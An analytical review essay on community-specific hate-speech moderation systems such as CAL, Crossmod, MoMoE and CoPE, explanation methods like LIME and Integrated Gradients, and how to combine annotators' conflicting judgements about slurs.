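Before training on any Wikipedia edits, some adapters were nearly useless. The swearing adapter had an average recall of 51%, about what random guessing would give. The scores for the anti-LGBTQIA+ adapter suggest that it caught roughly nine in ten anti-LGBTQIA+ attacks but also flagged around seven in ten of the other edits.

To find out why, Freitas dos Santos and colleagues gave each word a relevance score, which measures how far the word pushed an adapter towards or away from the verdict "violation". In the Slack data, "gay", "penis" and "sex" had high scores for swearing, because many of the sentences labelled as swearing also contained sexual or homophobic content. The adapter then labelled Wikipedia edits containing these words as swearing, while the person who labelled those edits had often put them in other classes.

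The anti-LGBTQIA+ adapter had the opposite problem. It relied on words such as "d***", "f***" and "sex", which on Wikipedia were more typical of sexual harassment. Training on Wikipedia edits made these words less relevant to its predictions and "gay" more relevant. In one edit, sexual words that had made the adapter more likely to predict "anti-LGBTQIA+ attack" made it less likely to do so after training. In the racism adapter, the N-word, "Jew" and "Muslim" became more relevant, and general swear words became less so. Freitas dos Santos suggests that 32 racist edits were too few for this adapter to drop its old associations completely, which would explain why its precision did not improve.

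These shifts are evidence that the communities sort violations differently, which is a narrower claim than the researchers' interpretation that they mean different things by a violation. All 639 edits were violations, so the experiment provides no evidence about where either community draws the line between permitted and forbidden edits. When an adapter mistook sexual harassment for an anti-LGBTQIA+ attack, for example, it put a forbidden edit in the wrong category. Two communities could forbid exactly the same edits and still produce these shifts if they categorized those edits differently.

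Without regular edits, an adapter only has to separate racism from other abuse, and it can succeed by treating "Jew" and "Muslim" as signs of racism. But Wikipedia has many harmless sentences about Jews and Muslims. CAL is supposed to check every edit before publication, and it might flag many ordinary ones if it sent them straight to these adapters. A community could first screen edits with a general hate-speech detector like LaMAL's, but the researchers did not test this combination.

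Kim and colleagues point out that even subreddits with the same rule, such as "Be civil", apply different criteria for what breaks it. A new community that borrows examples of violations therefore also takes on someone else's judgement of what counts as one, and has to correct that judgement with examples of its own.

### One author in the role of the community

Freitas dos Santos, not Wikipedia's editors, assigned the six classes, working from edits that paid workers had already labelled as vandalism. The 2023 paper states that one of its authors played the part of the community's members. No second person classified the same edits, so we cannot measure how often another reader would have agreed.

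The thesis describes these labels as reflecting one of many possible community views. It argues that the choice does not matter much, because the aim was to show that the system can adapt to any labels, whether they come from one moderator or many people. That is reasonable as a claim about software, since CAL could presumably have learned a different person's classes if that person had sorted the edits.

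This result is weaker evidence that CAL learned a community's view. The adapters learned how one researcher classified abuse, starting from what outsiders had called vandalism. One careful person probably sorts similar edits in similar ways, so their view is easier to learn than the view of a group whose members disagree. To show that the adapters had learned Wikipedia's view, the researchers would have needed labels from many editors and a test of whether the adapters' classifications matched the judgements of editors who had not supplied labels.

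The experiment also did not test the thesis's motivating example, the use of the N-word as a greeting among African Americans. None of the three borrowed datasets was chosen to represent a community that accepts the word. A direct test of transfer would move a model from a community that treats the word as an offence to one that accepts it, and check whether the model stopped flagging the greeting while still flagging attacks.

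### Combining the verdicts of many communities

An older line of research on Reddit used real moderators' decisions. A team led by Eshwar Chandrasekharan built a detector that compared posts with those from nine other online communities. According to Georgia Tech (2017), it identified abusive posts with about 75% accuracy in a community it had not been trained on. A version trained on the community's own moderation reached about 91%, but only after 100,000 examples, which a small forum might never have.

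*Crossmod* (2019) describes the team's later system, which polls an ensemble of classifiers trained on past moderator decisions, much as Chandrasekharan and colleagues had done to find Reddit's shared norms. CAL adjusts borrowed knowledge to fit the new community, whereas Crossmod estimates how many other communities would share a judgement. Crossmod can therefore be useful on a forum's first day, but it will tend to miss a norm that hardly any other community has.

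The researchers interviewed 11 moderators from ten subreddits while designing Crossmod, then tested it on conversations from two subreddits with over ten million subscribers each. Four moderators reviewed a sample of comments. Crossmod's predictions matched their judgements 86% of the time, and it caught more than 87.5% of the comments they would have removed. The moderators said they would have removed 95.3% of the comments it flagged, yet 98.3% of those comments were still online. Chandrasekharan later said in a talk at the University of Illinois's computer science department that a Reddit community with over 14 million members was using the system.

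Language models made it practical to build stronger classifiers for individual communities. *SLM-Mod* (2024) recommends fine-tuning a small language model for each subreddit, since moderators can't afford to adapt a large one. But training each model still requires thousands of past moderation decisions. In *MoMoE*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tried to combine the two approaches. They fine-tuned a small model on comments from each of seven subreddits, including r/politics, r/Games and r/science, and used these "experts" to moderate 30 subreddits they hadn't been trained on.

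The system estimates how closely a new comment resembles the comments in each of the seven subreddits and weights each subreddit's expert accordingly. Suppose the r/politics expert has a weight of 0.6 and votes to remove a comment, while the r/AskReddit and r/science experts, with weights of 0.3 and 0.1, vote to keep it. The weight for removal is 0.6, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so the system removes the comment. In one version, a single expert had more than half the weight in 73% of cases, so its vote alone determined the result. A simple majority vote among the most relevant experts worked better.

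The best version reached an F1 of 0.72 on the new subreddits, compared with 0.66 for a single model trained on all seven sources. GPT-4o, a large general model from 2024, scored 0.52 without fine-tuning. The labels were Reddit removals from 2016 and 2017. These scores are not comparable with CAL's because the data and the task were different.

Performance varied a lot between communities. In a version built on Meta's Llama model, F1 ranged from 0.45 on r/hillaryclinton to 0.78 on r/Overwatch, a gaming subreddit. The weighting may explain part of this, because it depends on whether comments sound alike, and communities that discuss the same topics can have very different norms. A comment criticising Hillary Clinton probably resembles many comments on r/politics, but a forum for Clinton's supporters may remove criticism that a general politics forum allows.

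Goyal and colleagues also built a version with five experts for broad types of violation, such as incivility and spam, instead of seven for communities. Its results were steadier, with F1 between 0.58 and 0.69, but its best overall score was only 0.67. Adding more of these experts to the vote did not help. A hateful comment may break only the norm of civility, so the experts on spam and low-effort posts can correctly find no violation and still outvote the expert that detected the incivility. Voting is a reasonable way to combine several communities' judgments on whether to remove a comment, but it doesn't suit these experts, because a comment needs to break only one norm to be a violation.

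### Giving the model a policy instead of examples

More recent systems let a community change how a model behaves by rewriting its instructions. CoPE (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) is a language model with nine billion weights, trained to label content according to whatever written policy it receives. Its training method, Contradictory Example Training, is meant to teach it to interpret a policy rather than memorise one. CoPE runs on a single consumer graphics card. In tests covering seven kinds of harmful content, it was at least as accurate as the leading models of the time, which were about a hundred times its size.

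This could let a small community do without borrowed examples and adapters, because members could add a new class of violation by writing a paragraph describing it. The results would then depend on their wording, and Hart's argument about open texture applies to a policy for a machine as much as to one for a moderator. A policy can't spell out distinctions that members have never put into words, such as which uses of a slur sound affectionate, but examples might convey some of them.

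*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compared the two approaches on Bluesky, a social media platform, by giving general-purpose models either the platform's written policy or examples of its past moderation decisions. On randomly chosen posts, the models reached an F1 of 0.60 with the policy, nearly three times the score of Bluesky's existing system, and 0.59 with the best method of choosing examples. A specialised safety model with a built-in definition of harmful content was ineffective.

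Bluesky is a large platform, so the result may not hold for a small forum. It suggests that a new community without a record of decisions could start with a written policy and lose little, and that a community with unwritten norms could start with examples. At an F1 of about 0.6, either community would still need people to check many verdicts.

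## Explaining the learned meaning to members

People can properly check a system's verdict only if they know what produced it. Suppose a forum's classifier blocks a post and shows the author only the word "violation". The author may not know what to change, and a member who thinks the classifier has misunderstood the norm can't point to the mistake.

Freitas dos Santos wants explanations to help with both problems. Other members would see the same explanation as the author and could discuss it if they disagreed with the verdict. Their conclusions would become feedback. In the thesis, Freitas dos Santos left that discussion to future work.

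Developers need explanations too, because a classifier can score well by relying on irrelevant features. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) examined a classifier that distinguished messages about atheism from messages about Christianity with 94% accuracy. It relied partly on the word "Posting" from the message headers. The word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

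An explanation can describe the classifier or the norm. "The word 'Posting' raised the score" is true of the classifier and useful to a developer, but it would teach a member nothing about atheism. Most methods that researchers have applied to learned norms describe the classifier.

### LIME

For the vandalism ensemble, Freitas dos Santos used LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced. LIME works with any classifier because it relies only on how the output changes when the input changes.

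To explain why a classifier flagged a post, LIME makes many copies of the post and deletes randomly chosen words from each. The classifier then gives every copy a probability of being a violation. LIME looks for a simple formula that comes close to these probabilities:

g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

Here zᵢ is 1 if the copy still contains word *i* and 0 if it doesn't, and w₀ is a constant. The weight wᵢ is the word's relevance score, and it is negative if the word pushed the classifier away from "violation". LIME chooses the weights that make this total as small as possible:

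sum over all copies z of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

In this formula, f(z) is the classifier's probability for the copy, so the squared term measures the simple formula's error. The factor π(z) = exp(−D² ÷ σ²) gives more influence to copies that resemble the original post. D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ controls how quickly the influence fades with distance. LIME also limits how many words can have nonzero weights, to keep the explanation short enough to read. For the vandalism ensemble, it varies features such as the number of swear words instead of deleting words.

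The method is fast enough for many forums. In 2016 it took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a verdict from an ensemble of 1,000 decision trees, using 5,000 altered copies. But the formula only approximates the classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the classifier behaves in a complicated way even for posts very similar to the original, there may be no simple formula that describes it faithfully. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits and telling the user.

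### Integrated Gradients

Freitas dos Santos used Integrated Gradients for the text models LaMAL and CAL. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced this method for neural networks. A gradient is the rate at which a network's output changes when one of its inputs changes slightly.

Gradients at the post itself can mislead. If a post contains so much abuse that the network is already certain, a slight change to any one word makes almost no difference. Every gradient may then be close to zero, although the words clearly caused the verdict. Integrated Gradients avoids this by starting from a baseline, an input with no content, and adding up the gradients on the way to the real post:

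score of input *i* = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) ÷ ∂xᵢ] dα

Here x is the post, x′ is the baseline and F is the network's output. As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the post. For text, the baseline sets all the numbers that represent each word to zero. A word's relevance score is the sum of the scores of its numbers.

A computer approximates the integral by averaging the gradients at evenly spaced points along the line, then multiplying the average by the difference between the input and the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to come within 5% of the right total.

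Members could check the total because the word scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), the network's output for the post minus its output for the baseline. This property is called completeness. If the network gives a post a probability of 0.95 and the baseline 0.05, the scores must add up to 0.90. LIME's scores are not guaranteed to add up this way.

A baseline is harder to justify for text than for images, where a black image is a real image with nothing in it. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that a row of zeros does not correspond to any sentence someone could write, but they defend using it because training tends to give unimportant words small numbers.

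They also argued that theirs was the only method of its type to treat interchangeable inputs alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and prove uniqueness under several other sets of requirements. All these results concern the fairest way to divide an output among the inputs, which may not be what a member needs to understand what the rule forbids.

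### Two words that break a rule only together

Some of the Reddit comments that Chandrasekharan and colleagues studied compared immigrants to rubbish. Suppose a very simple model has two inputs. The input x₁ is 1 if a post contains "immigrants" and 0 if it doesn't, and x₂ does the same for "rubbish". The model multiplies them:

F(x₁, x₂) = x₁ × x₂

Neither word is a violation alone, but a post with both gets an output of 1. On the straight line from the baseline (0, 0) to the post (1, 1), both inputs equal α at every point. The gradient for x₁ is x₂, which is therefore also α:

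score of "immigrants" = (1 − 0) × ∫₀¹ α dα = 0.5

The same calculation gives "rubbish" 0.5. The two scores add up to 1, as completeness requires. (With 20 points instead of an exact integral, each score comes out at 0.525, so the total is 5% too high.)

Now compare a model that averages the two inputs. It treats each word as half a violation whether or not the other is present.

| Words in the post | Output of the multiplying model | Output of the averaging model |
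|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only "immigrants" | 0 | 0.5 |
| Only "rubbish" | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Score of each word when both appear | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two models disagree about every post that contains just one of the words, yet Integrated Gradients gives the same explanation for both models. A post's author who saw the two words highlighted equally might conclude that the forum disapproves of mentioning immigrants. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address interactions between inputs.

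LIME has a similar difficulty. If all four combinations in the table count equally, its best formula for the multiplying model is −0.25 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, so each word again scores 0.5. If the closeness setting is changed so that the one-word copies count half as much as the original and the empty copy a tenth as much, each word scores 0.8, even though the classifier is the same. LIME's fit does at least provide a warning, since it is perfect for the averaging model and poor for the multiplying model. With equal weights, the formula predicts 0.75 for the full post, where the true output is 1.

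For this post, it would be more useful to tell the author that deleting either word would have made it acceptable. This is harder with real posts. A post of 30 words contains 435 pairs of words, and the reason for a violation may involve several words, an earlier message or the identity of the speaker. Neither method can score information that the classifier never received. If a system's input doesn't include the fact that the speaker in the Berlin video is gay, highlighting the transcript won't reveal that this fact was missing.

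### From word scores to a community's list

Scores for one post can help its author, but members need more than one post's scores to see what the system has learned about their norm. CAL adds up each word's relevance scores over all its occurrences in the data. Freitas dos Santos and colleagues compared an adapter before and after training on Wikipedia by taking the 15 words with the highest totals at each stage and showing how each word's total had changed.

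Adding up scores favours common words. A word that appears 100 times with a score of 0.1 gets a total of 10, while an unmistakable slur that appears twice with a score of 0.9 gets 1.8. The vaguer word would rank far above the slur. Averaging the scores would remove this bias, but a rare word's average would depend on one or two posts.

Adding up a word's scores across posts can also hide the context that makes the word acceptable. Suppose a model flags a slur unless the post also contains a friendly greeting, so that its output is x₁ × (1 − x₂), where x₁ stands for the slur and x₂ for the greeting. In a post with only the slur, Integrated Gradients gives the slur a score of 1. In a post with both, it gives the slur 0.5 and the greeting −0.5, which cancel out, and the model accepts the post. Ten of these friendly posts therefore add 5 to the slur's total, as much as five posts with only the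 slur would. A member reading the list would see a high score for the slur and might think the model had never learned the exception.

Freitas dos Santos cautions that the list summarizes explanations of individual posts and does not explain the model as a whole. Readers can easily miss that distinction once a forum publishes a ranking of its "most offensive" words. Members could also use the list to evade the system. *Can Interpretability Layouts Influence Human Perception of Offensive Sentences?* (Freitas dos Santos, Osman and Schorlemmer, 2024) describes an experiment by Arora and colleagues in which people edited hotel reviews to make a model less confident in its verdict. Explanations of single reviews did not help them predict what the model would do, but a general list of influential words helped them lower its confidence.

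### A test with 114 people

Freitas dos Santos, Osman and Schorlemmer then tested whether explanations change people's views of what counts as hate speech. They recruited 114 people through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies, and randomly divided them into three groups of 38. The groups had the same mix of men and women, and of black and white participants.

Everyone read the same 20 sentences, ten that the researchers had classed as racist and ten as misogynistic. For each sentence, participants rated how far they agreed with the classification on a seven-point scale, then saw the sentence again with an explanation and rated their agreement a second time. One group saw the sentence with its relevant words highlighted, another saw a list of the words with the highest totals, and the third saw both. Each person gave 40 ratings, and the study collected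 4,560 in all.

The researchers analysed the ratings with a generalized additive model, a statistical method that estimated the effects of layout, gender, ethnicity, individual participant and sentence together. The table compares each layout with showing no explanation. The estimates are on the statistical model's own scale, and the p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the layout had no effect.

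| Layout | Estimated effect | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted words | −0.22 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Word list | −0.02 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Both | −0.02 | 0.66 | 0.98 |

No layout had a significant effect or differed significantly from the others. Gender and ethnicity had no significant effect either. But ratings varied greatly between people and between sentences (p < 0.0001 for both).

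Explanations may still have an effect that this study missed. The researchers chose the group size to detect a large effect, a difference of 0.84 standard deviations (Cohen's d). They took this figure from an earlier study of explanations. In a simple comparison of two groups of 38, a medium effect of 0.5 would reach significance a little under 60% of the time, and a small effect of 0.2 about one time in seven.

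The analysis may have made smaller effects even harder to find. Everyone rated each sentence twice, so the most sensitive test would compare each person's two ratings of the same sentence. But the paper reports 38 degrees of freedom for sentences in this analysis and 19 in its comparison of the groups, which suggests the software treated the two showings of each sentence as different sentences. If so, the large differences between sentences could have hidden modest changes in people's ratings.

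The sentences also left participants little room to change their minds. One said the language was so obvious that choosing an answer was quick, and another said the scores had mostly confirmed what they already thought. A reclaimed slur or a joke between friends would have been a harder test. Participants may also have repeated the rating they had just given to seem consistent.

If the purpose is to collect corrections, it may be good that the explanations did not sway people, because a system that persuaded members to accept its view would receive feedback that repeated its mistakes.

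Some comments show what useful corrections might look like. One participant complained that the AI was "unaware of racial nuances behind certain phrases", such as "big lipped", which it hadn't highlighted. The researchers suggest that such terms may appear only once or so in the training data. Another participant found the highlighting "strangely unfocused" in places. A third thought the system had overrated some harmless sentences, including one about royal strippers that read like a history book.

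Freitas dos Santos and colleagues conclude that explanations can prompt people to correct a model. The evidence for this is weak, because only four of the 114 comments concerned the model's accuracy and participants had no way to submit corrections. Still, a developer can learn more from the comment about "big lipped" than from a bare "I disagree", and the participant could make that comment only because the highlighting showed what the system had missed.

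### Citing the rule

Moderators usually explain a removal by citing a rule instead of highlighting words in the post, as in the replies that Park and colleagues collected from Reddit. The author learns from the citation which norm the moderators applied, but may not learn what in the post broke it. Some notices don't even name the rule. A participant in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025), an interview study about moderation, complained that TikTok tells users only that their content was removed for "a Community Guidelines violation".

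The Berlin video shows why an author may need more than either method provides. The user already knew the slur was there, so highlighting it would not help, and citing the rule on hateful conduct would not explain why the exception for reclaimed words didn't apply. A better notice might read, "We remove slurs unless people clearly use them about themselves. We could not tell whether you belong to the group." The user could then say whether they do, and other members could argue about whether the forum should require that information.

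To produce such a notice, a system must represent the exception and record which condition failed. The adapters in CAL do not record this, since they learn one score for each class of violation. Someone would have to connect their outputs to the written rule.

Moderators also need explanations that fit the decision they are making. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) tested this with professional moderators. Generic explanations did not make them faster and were often ignored, while structured explanations cut their decision time by 7.4%. The result suggests that the form of an explanation matters as well as its presence, although faster decisions aren't necessarily better.

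### Whether explanations change what people post

In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after their posts were removed. Only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate, and 37% did not understand the reason. Those who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to say they would post again.

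In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) examined a sample of 32 million Reddit posts to see what users actually did. Users who received explanations had lower odds of having later posts removed, and explanations from human moderators worked no better than those from bots. But these users also posted less afterwards, contrary to what people had said in the survey. Some may have learned the norm, while others may just have become more cautious.

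*Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* (Alsup, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a newer study by Guohou Shan and Liangfei Qiu, who followed about 10,000 users in 40 subreddits. After a removal, users tended to break fewer rules and receive more upvotes, and both tendencies were stronger if they had received an explanation or guidelines. Neither study assigned explanations at random. Moderators who explain removals may also write clearer rules, or may explain mainly to users who seem willing to learn.

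Explanations on Reddit are often public, so other members could learn from them too. Jhaver, Rathi and Saha (2023), in *Bystanders of Online Moderation*, compared people who had commented in a discussion containing a removal explanation with similar people who had not. They studied r/AskReddit, where bots wrote all the explanations in the month they examined, and r/science, where people wrote them. In both communities, the bystanders went on to post more, but moderators removed the same share of their posts as before.

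The researchers could not see who had read an explanation, so they assumed that anyone who commented in the discussion had. Some of these people probably left before the explanation appeared. People may also have learned about a single norm even though the removal rate did not change. Someone who reads why a moderator removed a slur may stop using slurs but still break the rule about titles.

The wording also matters, though perhaps differently for serious violations. In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) analysed 11.8 million removal messages sent to Reddit users between 2021 and 2025. They counted users as resisting if moderators removed an unusually large share of their later posts, as withdrawing if they sharply reduced their posting, and as complying if they did neither. Users who received messages from bots were more likely to comply and less likely to withdraw than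 those who received messages from human moderators. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people take a bot's decision less personally.

Longer and more elaborate messages were associated with more resistance, and this association was between four and five times as steep after harmful or illegal content as after account problems, such as an account being too new. However, messages that gave causes and reasons were associated with less resistance overall. A short message that states the reason might therefore work better than a long one, but the data cannot establish this, because moderators may write their longest messages to the users they expect to cause further trouble.

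It is also uncertain how far these findings apply to hate speech. Only about 131,000 of the messages, or 1%, concerned harmful or illegal content, and nearly half of all the messages came from bots enforcing account requirements. Removals can also fall because people have learned to avoid detection, and Jhaver, Rathi and Saha warn that explanations may give users clues about how to do so.

### Machine-written reasons and the duty to give them

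Most volunteer moderators don't have time to write an individual explanation for every removal. Jhaver, Rathi and Saha found no public explanations in their data from r/politics and r/technology, which each have millions of members. They propose exploring whether language models could write the explanations. Goyal and colleagues' ensemble of subreddit experts already produces an explanation after the experts have voted.

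An explanation written after the verdict can read well and still misstate what produced the verdict. Suppose a classifier flags the Berlin video just because it contains a slur, and a language model then writes that the speaker was mocking gay people. The user would object that the tone was affectionate. Members might agree and record a correction about tone, but the classifier did not use tone, so the correction would not address the actual error of flagging the video for the slur alone.

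Developers can test whether a verdict depended on the reason given for it by changing the relevant part of the post. If the reason given is a mocking tone, but the classifier also flags a plainly affectionate version, the explanation is wrong. The same test works when one language model both applies a written policy and gives reasons for its verdicts. The test shows whether the verdict depended on a reason, but not whether the reason is good.

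The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires companies that host users' content to give a clear and specific statement of reasons when they remove or restrict it, with a few exceptions such as deceptive bulk advertising. If the company relied on its own rules, the statement must identify the rule and explain why the content breaks it. The statement must also give the facts behind the decision, disclose any use of automated tools, and tell the user how to challenge the decision.

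Highlighting words would probably not satisfy this duty, because it doesn't identify a rule. Citing only "Community Guidelines" would probably fail too, because it doesn't explain how the content broke them. The law also requires the statement to be precise enough, as far as reasonably possible, for the user to appeal effectively. The Berlin user would need to be told that the dispute was about whether they were using the word to refer to themselves.

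## Combining members' conflicting judgements

Once members can see why a system removed a post, some will object and others will defend the removal. Systems such as FeDAL and CAL train on a single answer for each question and keep no record of who disagreed, so somebody has to decide how to turn conflicting answers into one label.

### Disagreement among the people a slur targets

A forum might try to avoid conflicting judgements by asking only the people whom a slur targets. Chance and colleagues tested how far such people agree. For each of three slurs (the f-slur, the n-word and the b-word), they selected 100 posts from Twitter and existing hate-speech datasets. Twenty-one people labelled the posts, each working on a slur that targets a group they belonged to: LGBTQIA+ people, Black people or women. They said whether each use was derogatory. They also said whether they would want a moderation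 system to report the post as hate speech, first if its author belonged to the group and then if the author did not.

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for the agreement people would reach by luck:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

For yes-or-no questions, the observed disagreement is the share of pairs of labels on the same post that differ. The expected disagreement is the share that would differ if labels were paired at random across all posts. Alpha is 1 when people agree perfectly, 0 when they agree as much as chance would predict, and negative when they agree less than that. Researchers generally consider an alpha of 0.80 high.

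Alpha was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.15 for the f-slur and 0.06 for the n-word. These figures appear to be averages over all seven questions in the task, one of which was optional. The annotators agreed most on whether a use was derogatory, but alpha for that question never exceeded 0.33. On whether to report a post by a member of the group, alpha was between 0.17 and 0.20 for all three slurs.

Alpha can be low even when people gave similar answers. Suppose two people each decide which of ten posts to report, and they agree on eight.

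| | Both "report" | Both "leave" | Split | Observed disagreement | Expected disagreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed posts | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Mostly hateful posts | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.19 | −0.06 |

In the second row, nearly every label is "report", so two people answering at random in those proportions would agree just as often. Something similar may explain the study's odd finding that alpha for reporting an n-word post was also −0.06 when annotators imagined that its author was not Black. They may mostly have agreed that such posts should be removed.

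Interviews with seven of the annotators suggest that personal history accounts for some of the disagreement. One trans interviewee did not reclaim the f-slur because they thought of it as a word that cisgender gay men had reclaimed. In other cases, people understood a post differently. One person took a post about wanting "a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, and another thought it was nonsense. More context might have settled what that post meant, but it would not settle who may use the f-slur.

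The sample was small, at 21 people, and unusual. Chance and colleagues recruited through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, which are networks for people in AI, and they do not claim that the results generalise. The paper also gives conflicting group sizes. One passage gives six annotators for the f-slur and nine for the b-word, and another gives the reverse. The paper's counts of missing answers fit the first version. The sample is large enough to show that members of a group can disagree sharply, but too small to estimate how much a whole group disagrees.

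The researchers also compared the labels with Perspective API, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores text for toxicity. For each post, they measured the gap between the share of annotators who would report it and the tool's score for attacks on identity. For the n-word, the average gap was 0.14 when annotators imagined an author who wasn't Black and 0.42 when they imagined a Black author. The tool's score depends only on the text, so it was the same for both authors, and it was never below 0.40 for an n-word post. For the f-slur, the gap was about 0.30 in both cases, though one post in that set used the word in its British sense, to mean cigarettes. For the b-word, the gap was slightly smaller for posts by women. The comparison can't be rerun after December 31, 2026, when the service closes, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

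### Five votes and several verdicts

Suppose someone on a forum greets a friend with the f-slur, and five members vote on whether the post breaks the ban on hate speech. The two gay members consider the post acceptable, and the other three consider it a violation. The table shows what happens to the post under different ways of combining the votes.

| Method | Violation | Acceptable | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
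| Majority vote | 3 | 2 | Remove |
| Gay members' votes count double | 3 | 4 | Keep |
| Jury of one gay member and two others | 2 | 1 | Remove |
| Jury of two gay members and one other | 1 | 2 | Keep |
| Each member's own label applies to what they see | 3 | 2 | Hide from three, show to two |
| Keep the full distribution, and send posts between 30% and 70% to a moderator | 60% | 40% | Moderator decides |
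| Members discuss the post, and one changes their vote | 2 | 3 | Keep |

Members change their minds only in the last row. The verdict depends on the method, and in several rows also on a number someone had to choose. Doubling the weight of gay members' votes clears the post of violating the ban, but multiplying it by 1.4 would not. If the forum sent only posts between 45% and 55% to a moderator, this post would count as a violation.

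### What a majority vote leaves out

There is a good argument for majority voting here. If a norm's meaning is the line a community draws, there may be no fact about whether the greeting is hate speech beyond what members currently think. On that view, the majority's answer is the ground truth, meaning the labels a model should reproduce. Majority voting also treats members equally and lets the norm change as their opinions change.

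A majority of those who vote may not be a majority of the community, particularly if some people stay silent or others coordinate their votes. A small group can also lose every vote about words that target it. Majority voting also gives a post condemned three to two the same label as one that everybody condemned.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines what majority voting erases in HateXplain, a public dataset of 20,148 posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on almost half of the posts. On 405 of the 950 disputed posts in the test set (42.6%), the workers split only between "hate speech" and "offensive".

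Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that disagreement concentrates at this boundary. The concentration is fairly modest, since three labels form three pairs and an even spread would put about a third of the splits at each boundary. How much it matters also depends on the rule. A forum that bans both kinds of post would remove all 405 posts whichever label was chosen, while a forum that bans only hate speech would have to decide each one.

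Some of the workers may just have been careless. To test this, the researchers compared the words that each worker had highlighted as the reason for a label. For each pair of workers, they divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number either had. This overlap was at least 0.5 for 58% of the pairs who chose different labels, and some of these pairs highlighted exactly the same words. Workers whose highlights overlapped this much had evidently noticed the same things and judged them differently. That makes carelessness less likely, although a worker can highlight the right word and still misunderstand the definition of "offensive".

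Muhumuza and colleagues then trained BERT, a language model from 2018, in three ways. The first version learned the majority label. The second learned the shares of the vote, so a two-to-one split became 67% and 33%. The third followed *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) in having a separate output for each of 106 annotators, and it averaged the predictions from these outputs. All figures in the table are percentages.

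| | Majority label | Vote shares | One output per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unanimous posts | 80.1 | 80.2 | 82.6 |
| Accuracy on split posts | 57.9 | 57.7 | 54.5 |
| Predictions on split posts that matched a minority label | 29.1 | 30.8 | 30.7 |
| Average confidence when wrong about a split between "hate speech" and "offensive" | 71.0 | 64.8 | 49.5 |

The researchers stress that neither later method improved accuracy on split posts. But accuracy here appears to mean agreement with the majority, so a model that had learned the minority's view would score lower. If three people split two to one, one of them chosen at random would match the majority only 67% of the time. The third row better tests whether the methods recovered what the vote had discarded, and its figures hardly changed.

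A model that learned the vote shares perfectly would still give the majority's label as its best single answer, because 67% is more than 33%. The version with 106 outputs may have learned some individual views, but averaging its outputs amounts to taking another vote. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge this and say a system that let people weight the annotators might do better. They could not test one, because HateXplain doesn't record which groups the annotators belong to.

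The confidence scores did improve. The model trained on majority labels averaged 71% confidence on these contested posts when it got them wrong, while the version with separate outputs averaged about 50%. A forum could use low confidence scores to send contested posts to a person. The researchers argue that the real remedy is to change how people label posts, for example by using a scale from 1 to 5 instead of two categories. They may be right, but they did not test this.

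A defender of majority voting can accept most of this. The forum can use the majority label to decide what to do with the post and store the vote count separately. Any other rule gives some members more say than others, and those with less say will want an explanation.

### Giving more weight to the people targeted

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, give a reason not to rely on majority vote. If a statement may demean a group, the group's members are the people most affected and probably have the most relevant experience of the harm. But they may be a small part of the annotator pool, so a majority vote can override them simply because they are few.

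*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) measured how often members of a group and non-members disagree about whether a post is toxic. The study used 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQ+ people. Each post was rated by three members of the group it was about and three non-members, all living in the United States. The posts were machine-written, and a language model also wrote the surrounding conversation for 4,302 of them, so the results may not carry over fully to real forums.

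Members and non-members disagreed about 27.5% of the posts. In most of these cases, non-members saw harm where members saw none, especially in posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jewish people. With posts about Asian people, non-members more often missed harm that members saw. Giving more weight to the people targeted therefore doesn't always mean removing more posts, and in the five-vote example it keeps the post up.

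Suvarna and colleagues also fine-tuned a Llama model on different sets of labels and tested how well each version matched the members' verdicts on 669 new posts.

| Labels used for training | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.3 |
| Non-members | 72.3 |
| Members and non-members combined | 74.9 |
| Members only | 75.2 |

They conclude that members' labels may give a more reliable signal, which a combined label dilutes. The results offer little support for the claim about dilution, because the last two rows differ by only 0.3 percentage points, or about two posts. The test also favoured training on members' labels, since it counted members' verdicts as correct. Training on any of these labels produced most of the gain. Even so, non-members' labels did worst, by about 19 posts, so a forum that asked only outsiders might lose some accuracy.

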